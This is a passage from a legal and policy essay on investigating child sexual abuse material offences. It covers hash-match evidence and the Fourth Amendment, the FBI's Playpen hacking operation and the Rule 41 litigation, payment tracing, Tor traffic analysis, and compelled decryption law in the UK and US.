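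In *Johnson*, Sullivan had already opened some of the videos when a prosecutor told him to apply for a warrant. The magistrate judge agreed there was probable cause but refused to sign the warrant because he thought police did not need one. Sullivan then opened all the files. The D.C. Circuit held that he was entitled to rely on the judge's advice, and that the advice gave him a lawful basis for viewing the files, independent of his first look.

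The Fourth Circuit upheld Lowers's conviction on another ground. The search of his parents' home found no CSAM, but seven months after the detective opened the files, Lowers agreed to interviews, let officers search his phone and laptop, and confessed. The court held that these voluntary acts had weakened the connection to the detective's unlawful search too much to justify excluding the evidence.

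Prosecutors cannot always rely on the good-faith exception. In *United States v. Braun* (2025), a federal trial judge in Wisconsin required a warrant and rejected the exception, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). Prosecutors also argued that the hash matches alone justified the search warrant, but they had not discussed how reliable the matches were.

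The exception also becomes harder to use once the law is clear. After *Lowers*, a Virginia detective who opens an unviewed file will find it much harder to claim an honest mistake than one who opened one in 2020.

### Why a duty to scan could endanger the evidence

All of these cases assume that the company's own scan was a private search. To decide whether it was, courts use the test from *Skinner*, a railway drug-testing case, and ask how far the government took part in the scan. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the government had "enlisted Google to search" the defendant's location data. Randolph answered in *Johnson* that nobody had enlisted Google to look for CSAM, because federal law says companies have no duty to monitor their customers.

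If Congress imposed such a duty, Randolph's answer would no longer work, and a court could treat the scan itself as a warrantless government search. Having an employee check each match would not solve the problem, because the employee would also be acting for the state. A later warrant might not solve it either if the match was the main evidence supporting the warrant.

The government could reply that the software is like a drug-sniffing dog, which the Supreme Court allows police to use without a warrant because it reveals only whether drugs are present. Randolph made this comparison in *Johnson*, but the Fourth Circuit rejected it as a justification for opening a matched file, because an officer may see something lawful. The comparison is stronger for the scan alone, if the scan finds only exact copies of correctly classified images.

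The government could also point out that the Court ultimately upheld the drug tests in *Skinner* because they served railway safety. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a public hospital's programme of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and giving the results to police, because the programme's immediate purpose was to gather evidence for law enforcement. Compulsory scanning for CSAM would be open to the same objection.

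A court that struck down the duty might still admit evidence gathered before its ruling. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court extended the good-faith exception to officers who reasonably relied on a statute that a court later held unconstitutional. Police could not rely on the statute in the same way after the ruling.

### The same step in the UK and the EU

British police do not need a warrant to open a file that a company has lawfully reported to them, but they usually need one to enter the suspect's home. EU law places more of the control earlier, by limiting what companies may scan and report. National courts decide whether to admit the evidence, within limits set by the right to a fair trial. Defendants may therefore dispute reports that came from scanning private messages between April and the end of July 2026, when the EU's permission for such scans had lapsed. Courts in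 different member states could rule differently.

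## Police infiltration and hacking of hidden services

Google reported Stephen Johnson, but nobody reports the users of a site that exists for sharing abuse images. The operator will not compare uploads with NCMEC's list, and often does not know who the users are.

Many of these sites are hidden services, which people can reach only through an anonymity network such as Tor. In *United States v. Levin*, the appeals judge Torruella (2017) describes how Tor passes a user's messages through volunteers' computers around the world, which hides the user's IP address. Tor also hides the site's location. Detectives therefore lack the kind of address they took to an internet provider in the case of the man in Leeds. Tor also has many lawful users, including journalists and dissidents, so police cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt.

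### Getting inside a site

An undercover officer can join a forum as an ordinary member, read what people post and look for clues to who they are. Some forums admit only people who contribute abuse images, because offenders assume that police are not allowed to. In 2020 German legislators responded by letting investigators, with a court's approval, use computer-generated images that do not show a real child.

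Police sometimes take over an administrator's account. Australian police ran a forum called Childs Play this way for nearly a year, until 2017. The Norwegian newspaper VG, which uncovered the operation, reported that the police posted an abuse image to avoid suspicion.

To seize a site, police must first find its server. In August 2014, Steven Chase of Naples, Florida, set up Playpen, a hidden service that had more than 150,000 members. Police found its server because he accidentally exposed its IP address that December. A foreign police agency noticed and told the FBI, whose agents seized a copy of the site, obtained warrants for email accounts and traced payments, according to Law & Crime. They arrested Chase on 19 February 2015, and a judge later sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

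### Thirteen days of running Playpen

The FBI now controlled the site but still could not see who was visiting it. The operation that followed had five steps:

1. Agents moved Playpen to a government facility in Virginia and kept it running from 20 February to 4 March 2015, the dates in Midpage's *United States v. Matish* (2016).
2. On 20 February a magistrate judge in Virginia, Theresa Buchanan, signed a warrant for what the FBI calls a network investigative technique, software that makes a suspect's computer reveal identifying data.
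3. When someone logged in with a username and password and downloaded content, the site sent extra instructions with it.
4. Those instructions made the computer send seven items to the FBI. The most important was its real IP address. The others included the computer's name, its operating system and the username of the person logged in to it.
5. Investigators asked the internet provider whose address it was, then applied for a second warrant to search the home.

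Alex Levin of Norwood, Massachusetts, was one of the people they found. A user called "Manakaralupa" had opened several abuse images in early March, and the IP address led to Levin's home. Agents searched his computer in August and reported finding eight illegal files. Other suspects had encrypted their files, which raises the question of whether police can make someone unlock a device.

Colin Fieman, a federal public defender who represented several Playpen defendants, told a judge that the FBI had hacked computers in 120 countries and territories outside the United States, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Transcript of Evidentiary Hearing Continued* (2016). He based this on records that the FBI had disclosed to him. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that the FBI had obtained more than 8,000 IP addresses, over 1,000 of them American.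 Silicon UK reported about 8,700 hacked computers.

The US Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to Prison for Engaging in a Child Exploitation Enterprise* gives the official results as of Chase's sentencing in 2017. At least 350 people had been arrested in the United States. Prosecutors had charged 25 people with producing abuse images and 51 with abusing children themselves, and investigators had identified or rescued 55 American children. Police abroad had arrested at least 520 people and identified and rescued at least 186 children.

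Other totals from the same period differ. The FBI counted 548 arrests abroad and 296 children identified or rescued, while The Independent reported 259 children outside the United States. None of these sources explains how officials defined "identified" or "rescued", so the range is safer to use than any single figure.

By the Justice Department's figures, police made roughly one arrest for every ten computers the FBI identified. An IP address may belong to a café or a shared house, and foreign police may not have followed up every lead. About one in seven of the Americans arrested faced prosecution for abusing a child. The best argument for the operation is that a possession investigation led police to abusers who may not have been reported.

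### Whether the state may run an illegal site

For nearly two weeks, people used a government server to share abuse images. Visitors downloaded thousands of them, according to the digital-rights group EFF. The operation is hard to reconcile with *Ferber*, because if a collector's copy harms the child, it does so whether he got it from Chase or from the FBI. Fieman also argued that the FBI had broken a federal law against reproducing abuse images and had never told Buchanan that it would distribute them.

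The government argues that closing Playpen at once would have sent its members to other sites before anyone could identify them. Agents could have disabled the images and left the rest of the forum running, but members would soon have noticed.

Defendants asked judges to dismiss their cases for outrageous government conduct. In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Motion to Compel FBI Playpen NIT* (2016), Judge Robert Bryan, who heard several Playpen cases in Tacoma, reduced the test to what the government did and what effect it had. Defendants had little chance of meeting the test, because they had chosen to log in and the distribution harmed the children in the images rather than the defendants. A federal appeals court rejected the outrageous-conduct argument in *United States v. Anzalone* (2019).

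The FBI's choice is defensible because of the number of children rescued, though nobody knows how many of them police would have found even if they had closed the site immediately. A judge should still decide whether police can keep a site running, and could set a time limit and ask why a shorter period would not be enough.

### A Virginia warrant for computers everywhere

In 2015, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allowed magistrate judges to authorise searches only in their own districts, with a few exceptions. Buchanan sat in the Eastern District of Virginia, and Levin's computer was in Massachusetts. The government argued that the software was like a tracking device, which a judge may authorise in one district even if the target then moves to another, but Levin's computer had never been in Virginia.

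By November 2016, judges in fourteen cases had found that the warrant did not comply with Rule 41, and in four cases they had excluded all the evidence from the software. In Levin's case, one of the four, trial judge William Young reasoned that a warrant from a judge without authority is no warrant at all, so the good-faith exception from *Leon* could not apply.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed him in October 2017. Torruella reasoned that there was little police misconduct to deter, because the agents had faced a new legal question, taken it to a judge and described in detail how the software worked. If anyone made a mistake, it was that judge. The warrant was also limited to computers that logged in to Playpen, so agents could not choose their own targets.

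Other appeals courts reached the same result by different routes:

- In *United States v. Horton* (2017), the Eighth Circuit held that the warrant was void from the start but that the good-faith exception still applied.
- In *United States v. Workman* (2017), the Tenth Circuit applied the exception without deciding whether the warrant was valid. The Supreme Court declined to hear Workman's appeal.
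- In *United States v. Werdene* (2018), the Third Circuit rejected the tracking-device argument and found a violation of the Fourth Amendment, but it also let prosecutors use the evidence.

In 2019 the Eleventh Circuit became the eleventh federal appeals court to rule on the warrant, and all eleven refused to exclude the evidence. Judge Newsom wrote the opinion, and he later wrote *Brillhart*.

Fieman had a good reply to the claim of good faith. In earlier hacking cases in Colorado and Nebraska, prosecutors had made clear on the warrant that the search would extend beyond the district. Then a magistrate judge in Texas refused to sign a hacking warrant because the search would take place outside his district, and the Justice Department asked for a change to Rule 41. The first page of the later Playpen warrant listed only the Eastern District of Virginia as the place to be searched, and the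 words "wherever located" appeared on page 29 of the application. Since the department had asked for the rule change, it must at least have suspected that the existing rule was a problem. In the Eleventh Circuit, Judge Tjoflat dissented on similar grounds. But the agents would be more blameworthy if they hid the problem from the judge than if they described it badly, and the mention on page 29 makes deliberate concealment harder to prove.

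### The dispute over the code

The FBI's software included an exploit, which used a flaw in the visitor's browser to get into the computer, and a payload, which collected the data and sent it back. Jay Michaud, a defendant in Washington State, asked to see all of the code. His lawyers argued that an exploit can change a computer's security settings, and that without the code they could not find out what it had done to Michaud's computer.

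Bryan at first refused to exclude the evidence against Michaud. He then ordered the government to show the defence the code, but it refused. In May 2016 he accepted that the government could keep the code secret but excluded the evidence the software had produced, because Michaud could not otherwise have a fair trial. The government appealed, but in March 2017 it dropped the case rather than disclose the code.

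Bryan heard the same dispute again in October 2016, involving three other defendants. This time prosecutors invoked the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets a judge examine secret material without the defence present. Prosecutors said they had offered the full payload and records of the network traffic, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Transcript of Evidentiary Hearing* (2016). The defence said the payload was incomplete. The government's expert, Brian Levine, testified that he had not reviewed the exploit.

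Most other judges refused to order disclosure of the code. The code matters less when police have found abuse images on a seized laptop, because a jury can consider those files and where they were stored. It matters much more if the only evidence that someone visited the site is the data the software sent back. Fieman pointed out that the software had sometimes failed to collect the hardware address, which suggests it did not work perfectly.

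The secrecy also affects people who never visited Playpen. Mozilla, whose Firefox browser supplies much of the code in the Tor Browser, told the court that the FBI appeared to have used the kind of flaw that could give an attacker complete control of a computer. Mozilla cannot fix such a flaw until it knows about it, and criminals may find it in the meantime, but police lose the technique once the flaw is fixed. The US government has an internal process for deciding when to tell manufacturers, but outsiders cannot check its decisions. A court-appointed expert could examine the code in secret for the defence, which would help make trials fairer but would not make browsers safer.

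### The 2016 change to Rule 41

The amended rule took effect on 1 December 2016. A magistrate judge in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred can authorise a remote search of a computer in another district if someone has used technology to hide its location. Buchanan would now have the authority to issue a warrant like hers. The Supreme Court sent the change to Congress, which let it take effect without a vote, although members of both parties had introduced bills to stop it. Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, argued that an outdated procedural rule should not let technology "create a lawless zone".

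The amendment did not settle what happens when the computer is abroad. The department had assured the rules committee that the change would not authorise searches in foreign countries. But a judge who signs a warrant for computers in unknown places cannot ensure that the search stays inside the United States. Playpen's visitors included people in Russia, China and Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Playpen*, and critics worried that those governments would feel entitled to hack Americans in return.

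Europol passed the FBI's leads to its member states, and many foreign police forces were willing to use them. The 520 arrests abroad suggest that few governments objected in this case. They might object if the offence were one their own laws do not recognise, such as insulting a foreign ruler.

### Following the payments

Police can also identify users of sites that charge for access by tracing payments. Kidflix was a streaming platform that 1.8 million users logged in to between April 2022 and March 2025. German and Dutch police seized its server on 11 March 2025, when it held about 72,000 videos. The Hacker News (2025) reported that investigators had identified 1,393 suspects by analysing payments, and that 79 of them were under arrest when police announced the operation. Hackread's *79 Arrested as Dark Web’s Largest Child Abuse Network ‘Kidflix’ Busted* reports that 39 children were rescued.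 Riehle's *Pedophile Platform “Kidflix” Shut Down* (2025) describes the operation as the largest against child sexual exploitation that Europol had handled.

Police from more than 35 countries took part, which avoided some of the objections to Playpen. The Council of Europe's *Albania, Germany and others* describes how German police and Europol passed intelligence to Albania, whose cybercrime unit investigated under Albanian law and arrested a 29-year-old man in Tirana. But the 1,393 suspects were about one in 1,300 of the platform's users. Payment analysis misses the many offenders who trade images for free.

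Operation Alice was the largest operation of 2026 by number of sites. Between 9 and 19 March, authorities from 23 countries closed more than 373,000 dark-web addresses run by one man in China and identified 440 of his customers (The Brussels Times' *Global crackdown shutters 373,000 dark web sites linked to criminal network*). He fraudulently advertised abuse material for between €17 and €215 in Bitcoin but never delivered anything, and he took more than €345,000 from about 10,000 people.

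A customer who pays such a site receives no file, so he has not committed a possession offence. Prosecutors may still charge an attempt, and German law expressly punishes anyone who sets out to obtain this material. The payment may also justify a search of his home, where police may find files from elsewhere. The number of addresses is therefore a poor measure of the operation's success. The outcomes of the cases against the 440 customers will be a better one, but more than 100 of those cases were still open in March.

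Norwegian police led a smaller operation in May and June that produced 28 arrests in seven countries and safeguarded three children. They had developed a method for tracing cryptocurrency in 2025, according to *Crypto tracing exposes child exploitation, with 28 arrested across seven nations* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *Norway police says 28 arrested in international child porn operation* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that the suspects had paid in Monero, a currency designed to hide who is paying whom. Operation TorNado, which ended in October 2026, led to 354 arrests in 14 countries, but it targeted dark-web sellers and buyers in general (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*).

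### Identifying Tor users in Germany

German police have also identified a Tor user without sending software to his computer. In September 2024 the ARD television programme Panorama and the online programme STRG_F reported that federal police had monitored computers in the Tor network, in some cases for months, and compared the timing of the traffic passing through them to find an administrator of Boystown, an abuse forum with more than 400,000 accounts. In December 2020 a Frankfurt court ordered the telecoms company Telefónica to tell police which of its customers were connecting to a particular Tor computer, and this information led police to their suspect.

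Police can use this method without revealing a browser flaw or distributing images, but it affects people they do not suspect. Telefónica had to look for everyone who connected to that computer, including lawful Tor users. A court order limited to one computer and a short period reduces the intrusion. The method may also not work for long, because the Tor Project, which develops the software, believes that newer versions protect against it.

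### The UK offence of running a service to facilitate abuse

Chase chose Playpen's hosting company, promoted its moderators and kept its software up to date, so prosecutors could charge him with running a criminal enterprise as well as possessing images. Eric Eoin Marques received 27 years in prison for conspiring to advertise abuse images on the dark web, in a case where investigators found millions of images on a hosting service (US Department of Justice's *Dark Web Child Pornography Facilitator Sentenced to 27 Years in Federal Prison*). Section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will give British prosecutors an offence aimed at people who run such services.

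The offence covers anyone who provides or helps to maintain an internet service, moderates or controls access to its content, or facilitates the sharing of content on it. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse, but need not show that they possessed any images. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, twice the maximum for possessing a CSA image-generator. Directors are liable on the same terms as under the image-generator offence.

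Because section 77 requires intention, it does not catch volunteers who run Tor computers or hosting companies that do not know what their customers store. It may also not catch a host who suspects abuse and does nothing, unless a jury infers from his conduct that he meant to help. Unlike the image-generator offence, section 77 has no express defence for investigators. A British officer who kept a seized site running could argue that she intended to catch its users. A separate law also lets police authorise undercover agents to commit crimes.

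UK nationals and companies can commit the offence anywhere in the world. A UK resident who is not a national can commit it abroad only if the conduct is also a crime there. The official text of 25 August 2026 marked section 77, like section 72, as not in force.

Even once it comes into force, the offence would be difficult to use against the man behind the Alice sites. He was in China, and section 78 covers what foreigners do abroad only if they are living in the UK or have become British when the case begins. He could also argue that he only wanted people's money and never intended to help anyone obtain abuse images.

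## Searching devices and compelling decryption

Police who trace a forum member's internet connection or a customer's payment know that he once asked for prohibited files. A possession conviction requires proof that he has them, and the evidence is usually on his phone, laptop or external drives.

In England, officers normally enter a home with a magistrate's warrant or after an arrest, and may seize devices they reasonably believe to hold evidence. American police need a warrant to look inside a phone even when they have lawfully arrested its owner, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014). After that, the work is similar in both countries:

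1. Officers triage the devices. Software compares the files on each one with a hash list, such as the UK police database CAID, and a match tells them which device to examine first.
2. An examiner copies everything on the device and records a hash of the copy, so that the defence can check later that nobody has changed it.
3. The examiner searches the copy for prohibited files and for evidence of knowledge, such as folder names, viewing histories and messages.
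4. Prosecutors give the defence a report, and a defence expert may examine the copy.

A locked phone can stop a search at the start. Modern phones encrypt their data with a key that depends on both the passcode and a secret stored in the phone's hardware. An examiner who copies the memory without the passcode gets unreadable data, and the phone limits how often anyone can guess the passcode. Forensic companies sell tools that unlock some phones, but forensic laboratories already have long queues. Police can also ask a cloud-storage company for any copies it holds, or try to make the owner unlock the phone.

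### The British notice to decrypt

Section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets police serve a notice requiring a person to make encrypted data readable. Police must first have reasonable grounds to believe that the person has the key, which can be a password or passcode. The demand must be proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as preventing or detecting crime, and police must have no other reasonably practicable way to read the data.

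Police must first consult the National Technical Assistance Centre, a government unit that specialises in encrypted data, and usually need a judge's permission. The person can normally choose to hand over either the readable files or the key.

Under section 53, a person who knowingly fails to comply faces up to two years in prison, or up to five in cases involving national security or indecent images of children. Five years is also the maximum for possessing the images, so a suspect gains little by refusing if his phone contains evidence only of possession. If it contains evidence that he abused a child, he has a strong reason to refuse and accept the lesser conviction.

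Some people forget their passwords. If prosecutors show that a person had the key before police served the notice, the law presumes that he still has it. If he produces enough evidence to raise the issue, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he still had it. This protects people better than the image offences do, because those require the defendant to prove his defence.

In *R v S and A* (2008), the Court of Appeal considered whether a decryption notice forces people to incriminate themselves. It compared an encryption key to the key of a locked drawer, which exists regardless of what its owner wants and is neutral in itself. The judges accepted that knowing the key could count against someone if the files were incriminating, but held that the law was justified in overriding the privilege against self-incrimination, given the safeguards. A trial judge can still exclude evidence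 that would make the trial unfair.

### How often police use it

Police rarely use this power. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees covert and intrusive investigative powers, reported that the Centre received 108 applications in 2017 and declined two. Most concerned phones that police had seized after an arrest, often in investigations of drug supply or child sexual exploitation, and inspectors generally found the applications justified. Approvals rose to 139 in 2019, with no refusals.

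Authorities are much more likely to get data without the suspect's help. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 3,028 approved warrants for targeted equipment interference, which includes hacking a device, and 345,567 authorisations to obtain communications data, such as who contacted whom. Its main table of authorisations does not include section 49 notices.

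An approval does not show whether the person obeyed. Sir Christopher Rose, then Chief Surveillance Commissioner, gave fuller figures for the year to March 2009, soon after the power took effect. Police served 15 notices, and 11 people did not comply. Prosecutors charged seven of them and had convicted two by the time he reported. These cases are too few to establish a rate, and police practice and phones have since changed, but the figures suggest that a suspect who has decided not to talk may also ignore a notice.

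More recent figures would be easy to collect, because every public authority must keep a central record of its notices and whether people complied with each one, and IPCO's inspectors can examine these records. Divided oversight in the past may partly explain the gaps. IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2016) describes three commissioners, each responsible for part of the scheme. Since 2017 IPCO has overseen all of it, so it could publish annual totals for compliance and prosecution.

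In 2010 a court sentenced Oliver Drage, a 19-year-old whom police were investigating over child exploitation, to 16 weeks in custody for refusing to disclose a 50-character password. In 2018 Stephen Nicholson received 14 months in prison for withholding his Facebook password from detectives investigating the murder of Lucy McHugh, a 13-year-old girl in Southampton. The notice did not make him cooperate, but the sentence kept him in prison while police gathered other evidence, and a jury later convicted him of the murder.

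### Terrorism examinations at ports

Police have a much broader power at ports and airports. Under Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000, they can stop and question a traveller without grounds for suspicion, to find out whether the person appears to be involved in terrorism. They may hold the person for up to six hours, search and copy devices, and keep the devices for up to seven days, or longer if they need them as evidence.

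Travellers must answer questions and hand over information that officers ask for, and the courts have held that this includes passcodes. Wilful refusal carries up to three months in prison. Muhammad Rabbani, the director of the campaign group CAGE, refused to give his passcodes at Heathrow in 2016, saying his devices held confidential material from a client who alleged torture. A magistrate convicted him but did not imprison him, and the High Court dismissed his appeal.

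A power that requires no suspicion is easy to misuse. In April 2023 police stopped Ernest Moret, a French publisher on his way to the London Book Fair, and arrested him for refusing to unlock his devices. Jonathan Hall, the terrorism law reviewer, concluded that officers had used a counter-terrorism power for a public order matter. In November 2025 a judge acquitted Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, the far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson, who had refused to give officers his PIN at the Channel Tunnel. The judge thought police had stopped him mainly because of his political beliefs. In both cases the scrutiny came only after the stop.

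Section 178 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will extend these searches from the phone to online accounts. A senior officer who has not been involved in the stop may authorise a constable to extract information from accounts that someone had accessed on the device before the search began. Officers may take only what was accessible when the search began, and only while they hold the device. Even so, a phone may give access to years of email and cloud storage. The section had not taken effect by July 2026.

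The same extension applies to port stops aimed at hostile activity by foreign states. A separate 2025 power covers immigration offences such as people smuggling. According to *Border Security Asylum and Immigration Act Electronic device policy guidance*, officers can use it "at a lower threshold than other search and seizure powers", mainly when people arrive in small boats or hidden in lorries.

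### The 2026 power to scan travellers' devices

Border Force officers have long been able to open a suitcase and look for photographs or DVDs of child abuse. Customs law also let them make a traveller present a phone, but not unlock it. Since 29 April 2026, the day the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law, section 84 of the Act has let them require the traveller to unlock it.

If an officer has reasonable grounds to suspect that a person entering or leaving the country is carrying a device that stores child sexual abuse images, the officer may scan the device without involving a judge, using technology approved by a minister. The officer may also require the traveller to permit the scan and take any steps needed for it, such as unlocking the device. Refusing without a good reason is the offence of obstructing a customs officer, which carries a lower maximum sentence than ignoring a section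 49 notice.

The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that officers will use the 15-second CAID scan, which looks only for known files. The scan intrudes much less than a Schedule 7 search, but a man carrying new images of a child he has just abused abroad would pass it if he carried no known files.

The Act requires only that the minister approve the technology for finding child sexual abuse images, and does not itself limit searches to known files. A later minister could, without asking Parliament, approve software that guesses whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse. Such software would make many more mistakes than hash matching, and travellers would be relying on a government promise not to use it.

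To support the power, the factsheet cites a trial in which travellers could refuse an examination. Over 80 per cent agreed. Officers examined 44 devices, and 70 per cent of them (about 31) produced "actionable intelligence". A third of that intelligence, from about 10 devices, was relevant to child protection.

Even if the 44 devices had been a random sample, the true share behind the 70 per cent figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 56 and 82 per cent, and the share relevant to child protection between 13 and 37 per cent. The sample was probably not random, because officers would have had reasons for approaching those travellers. The factsheet does not describe how the travellers were chosen, so the figures cannot be used to predict results at another port or where officers have weaker grounds for suspicion.

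Two-thirds of the intelligence from the trial was unrelated to child protection, which a scan that looks only for known abuse images should not produce. Officers may also have questioned the travellers or examined the phones more fully. If so, the trial provides little evidence of how well a 15-second scan works by itself.

The trial did not show what was on the phones of travellers who refused, the people the new power is meant to deal with. The factsheet says officers will seize the device for a full forensic download if a traveller refuses. But officers must get past the lock to download the data, so police may still have to break into the phone or apply for a section 49 notice.

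American border officers can search a device without a warrant, and they searched about 47,000 devices in the year to September 2024. Courts disagree about how much suspicion a full forensic search requires. In *United States v. Cano* (2019), the Ninth Circuit allowed warrantless border searches of devices only for illegal files, not for other evidence of a crime. Under that rule, a border officer would have more freedom to look for CSAM than for a drug dealer's messages.

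### The American privilege and the foregone conclusion argument

Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody may be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". Whether this protects a passcode depends largely on a tax case that predates smartphones.

In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), taxpayers under investigation had given their lawyers papers prepared by their accountants. The tax authorities demanded the papers, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lawyers had to produce them. Prosecutors who want a suspect to unlock a phone adapt its reasoning as follows:

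1. The privilege covers only communications that are compelled, incriminating and testimonial, meaning that they convey what is in the person's mind. Police may therefore take a suspect's blood, since blood conveys no thoughts.
2. Nobody compelled the suspect to create the files on his phone, so the privilege does not protect their contents.
3. Handing something over can still be testimonial, because it implies certain facts. A person who produces papers in response to a demand admits that they exist, that he has them and that they are the ones described.
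4. If the government already knows those facts, they are a "foregone conclusion", and the person "adds little or nothing to the sum total of the Government's information".
5. Unlocking a phone implies only that the suspect knows the passcode. If police can already prove this, a judge may order him to unlock it.

Courts disagree mainly about the last premise. Some judges think that a suspect who unlocks a phone also admits that the files inside exist and that he has them, so police must already know about particular files. Others doubt that the argument applies to passcodes at all. In *Fisher* the government wanted a known set of accounting papers, while a phone may hold almost everything its owner has written or photographed.

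In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the Supreme Court refused to apply the argument to a man who had produced 13,120 pages of documents, because the government had not known what documents he had. In *Doe v. United States* (1988), the justices distinguished between forcing someone to surrender the key to a strongbox and forcing them to reveal the combination to a safe. A passcode seems more like the combination, although the English Court of Appeal treated it as a key.

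The implied admission is particularly important in possession cases, because someone who unlocks a phone containing CSAM helps prove that they controlled the files, which is part of the offence. A judge can reduce the unfairness by forbidding prosecutors to tell the jury who unlocked the phone, but the prosecutors would still have the files.

### How American courts have divided

| Court | Case | Could a judge compel the suspect? | What did prosecutors have to know beforehand? |
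|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit (federal) | *Apple MacPro*, 2017 | Yes | Not finally decided, but possibly only that he knew the passwords |
| Massachusetts | *Jones*, 2019 | Yes | That he knew the password, proved beyond reasonable doubt |
| New Jersey | *Andrews*, 2020 | Yes | That the passcodes existed and he had them |
| Illinois | *Sneed*, 2023 | Yes | That the passcode existed and he knew it |
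| Pennsylvania | *Davis*, 2019 | No | The argument does not apply to passwords |
| Indiana | *Seo*, 2020 | No | Which files were on the phone, and that she had them |
| Utah | *Valdez*, 2023 | No | The argument does not apply to a passcode given in words |

The first case concerned Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant. Investigators found signs on his computer that he had downloaded thousands of files whose hashes matched known CSAM, and believed the files themselves were stored on two encrypted external drives. His sister said he had shown her abuse images. Rawls said he could not remember the passwords, and a judge jailed him for contempt in September 2015.

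The Third Circuit upheld the contempt order in 2017. Rawls had not properly raised his Fifth Amendment argument in time, so the court looked only for an obvious error, which makes the ruling a weaker precedent. In 2020 the same court held that federal law limited his confinement to 18 months. By then he had spent more than four years in jail, about twice the usual British maximum for refusing a decryption notice, without being convicted of possessing anything illegal.

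Joseph Davis, the suspect in the Pennsylvania case, was also under investigation for CSAM. He told agents that his password had 64 characters, asked why he would give it to them, and said, "We both know what's on there." Four of the seven judges still held that the state could not make him reveal it. They reasoned that recalling a password uses the contents of the mind, and that the foregone conclusion argument applies only to demands for business records.

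New Jersey's highest court ruled the other way, four to three. The case concerned Robert Andrews, a sheriff's officer accused of warning a drug dealer about an investigation. Police had a warrant to search his two phones, and he did not dispute that they were his. The majority held that the passcodes had little value as testimony and that the state already knew everything that disclosing them would imply.

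The Indiana case involved Katelin Seo, whom police suspected of harassing a man with calls from disguised numbers. The detective could not identify the files he expected to find. Three of the five judges held that the order would give him information he did not have, so they overturned the contempt finding against her.

In Utah, Alfonso Valdez refused to give police his passcode, and prosecutors used his refusal against him at trial. The state's highest court overturned his conviction. It treated telling police a passcode as ordinary speech, distinct from unlocking a phone without revealing the passcode, and did not decide how the foregone conclusion argument would apply to unlocking.

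New Jersey's approach describes the act of entering a passcode more accurately, since a person can know the code without knowing every file on the phone. But police can nearly always show whose phone they have seized, so the privilege would seldom protect anyone's passcode under it. Indiana's approach preserves the privilege, but it helps the suspect police know least about, who may be the most careful offender. Massachusetts's high standard of proof addresses the separate risk that a judge will jail someone who really has forgotten the passcode.

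The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Andrews's appeal in 2021 and does not appear to have taken up the question since. Until it does, the answer depends on where police seize the phone and whether the case is in state or federal court.

### Fingerprints and faces

Many phones also open with a fingerprint or a face. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), a California officer had taken hold of a parolee's thumb and used it to unlock his phone. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not testimonial because, much like fingerprinting at a police station, it required no thought from him.

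The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brown* (2025). FBI agents had ordered Peter Schwartz, a defendant in the January 6 Capitol riot cases, to unlock a phone with his thumbprint. The judges held that by obeying he had communicated that he controlled the phone, that he knew how to open it, and which finger would unlock it.

The rulings are compatible, because the California officer moved the thumb himself while Schwartz had to act on an order. In practice, this distinction could give officers a reason to use force instead of asking. Section 49 avoids this problem because it concerns what a person can do to make data readable, whatever kind of key the device uses.

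### The same locked phone in three places

Suppose a cloud-storage company reports that a man has uploaded a known abuse image. Police arrest him and seize a phone locked with a six-digit passcode, which their forensic tools cannot open. They can prove the phone is his and that he unlocked it that morning, but they do not know whether it holds a copy of the image or anything else illegal.

In London, the detective consults the National Technical Assistance Centre and asks a judge for permission to serve a section 49 notice. She does not need to name a file on the phone. If the man refuses to comply, prosecutors can charge him under section 53, which carries up to five years in prison. He can be convicted even if the phone stays locked and no one learns what is on it.

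In New Jersey, the detective gets a warrant to search the phone, and prosecutors ask a judge to order the man to provide the passcode. Under *Andrews*, they need to show only that he knows it. If he refuses, the judge can hold him in contempt and jail him, but he can end his confinement by unlocking the phone. The man in London may have to serve his sentence even if he later changes his mind.

In Indiana, a warrant lets police search the phone but probably does not let them make the suspect unlock it. The company's report proves that he uploaded an image to an online account, and prosecutors could argue that a copy must also be on the phone. Under *Seo*, they would need evidence that it is there. They could offer him immunity for the act of unlocking, but after *Hubbell* they might be unable to use the files they found that way. The detective's better option is a warrant for the cloud account,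 because the company has already found one illegal file there and can open the rest without the suspect's help.

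## What enforcement achieves, what it costs and how often it errs

Police often have to close a case because they cannot unlock a phone or show who used it. Closed cases, arrests and convictions appear in separate sets of official figures. Possessing CSAM is the best documented of the possession offences, but judging how well the ban on it works means combining counts that measure different things.

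### Arrests and convictions in the UK

The National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility* (February 2026) reports that each month the agency and police forces arrest about 1,000 "potential offenders" and safeguard about 1,200 children. In one week in January they arrested 252 people, charged 118 of them and safeguarded 407 children. Courts sentenced 35 people that week. Monthly arrests have risen from 500 to 800 a few years ago, according to *1000 suspected paedophiles being arrested every month*, from the radio station Vibe 107.6.

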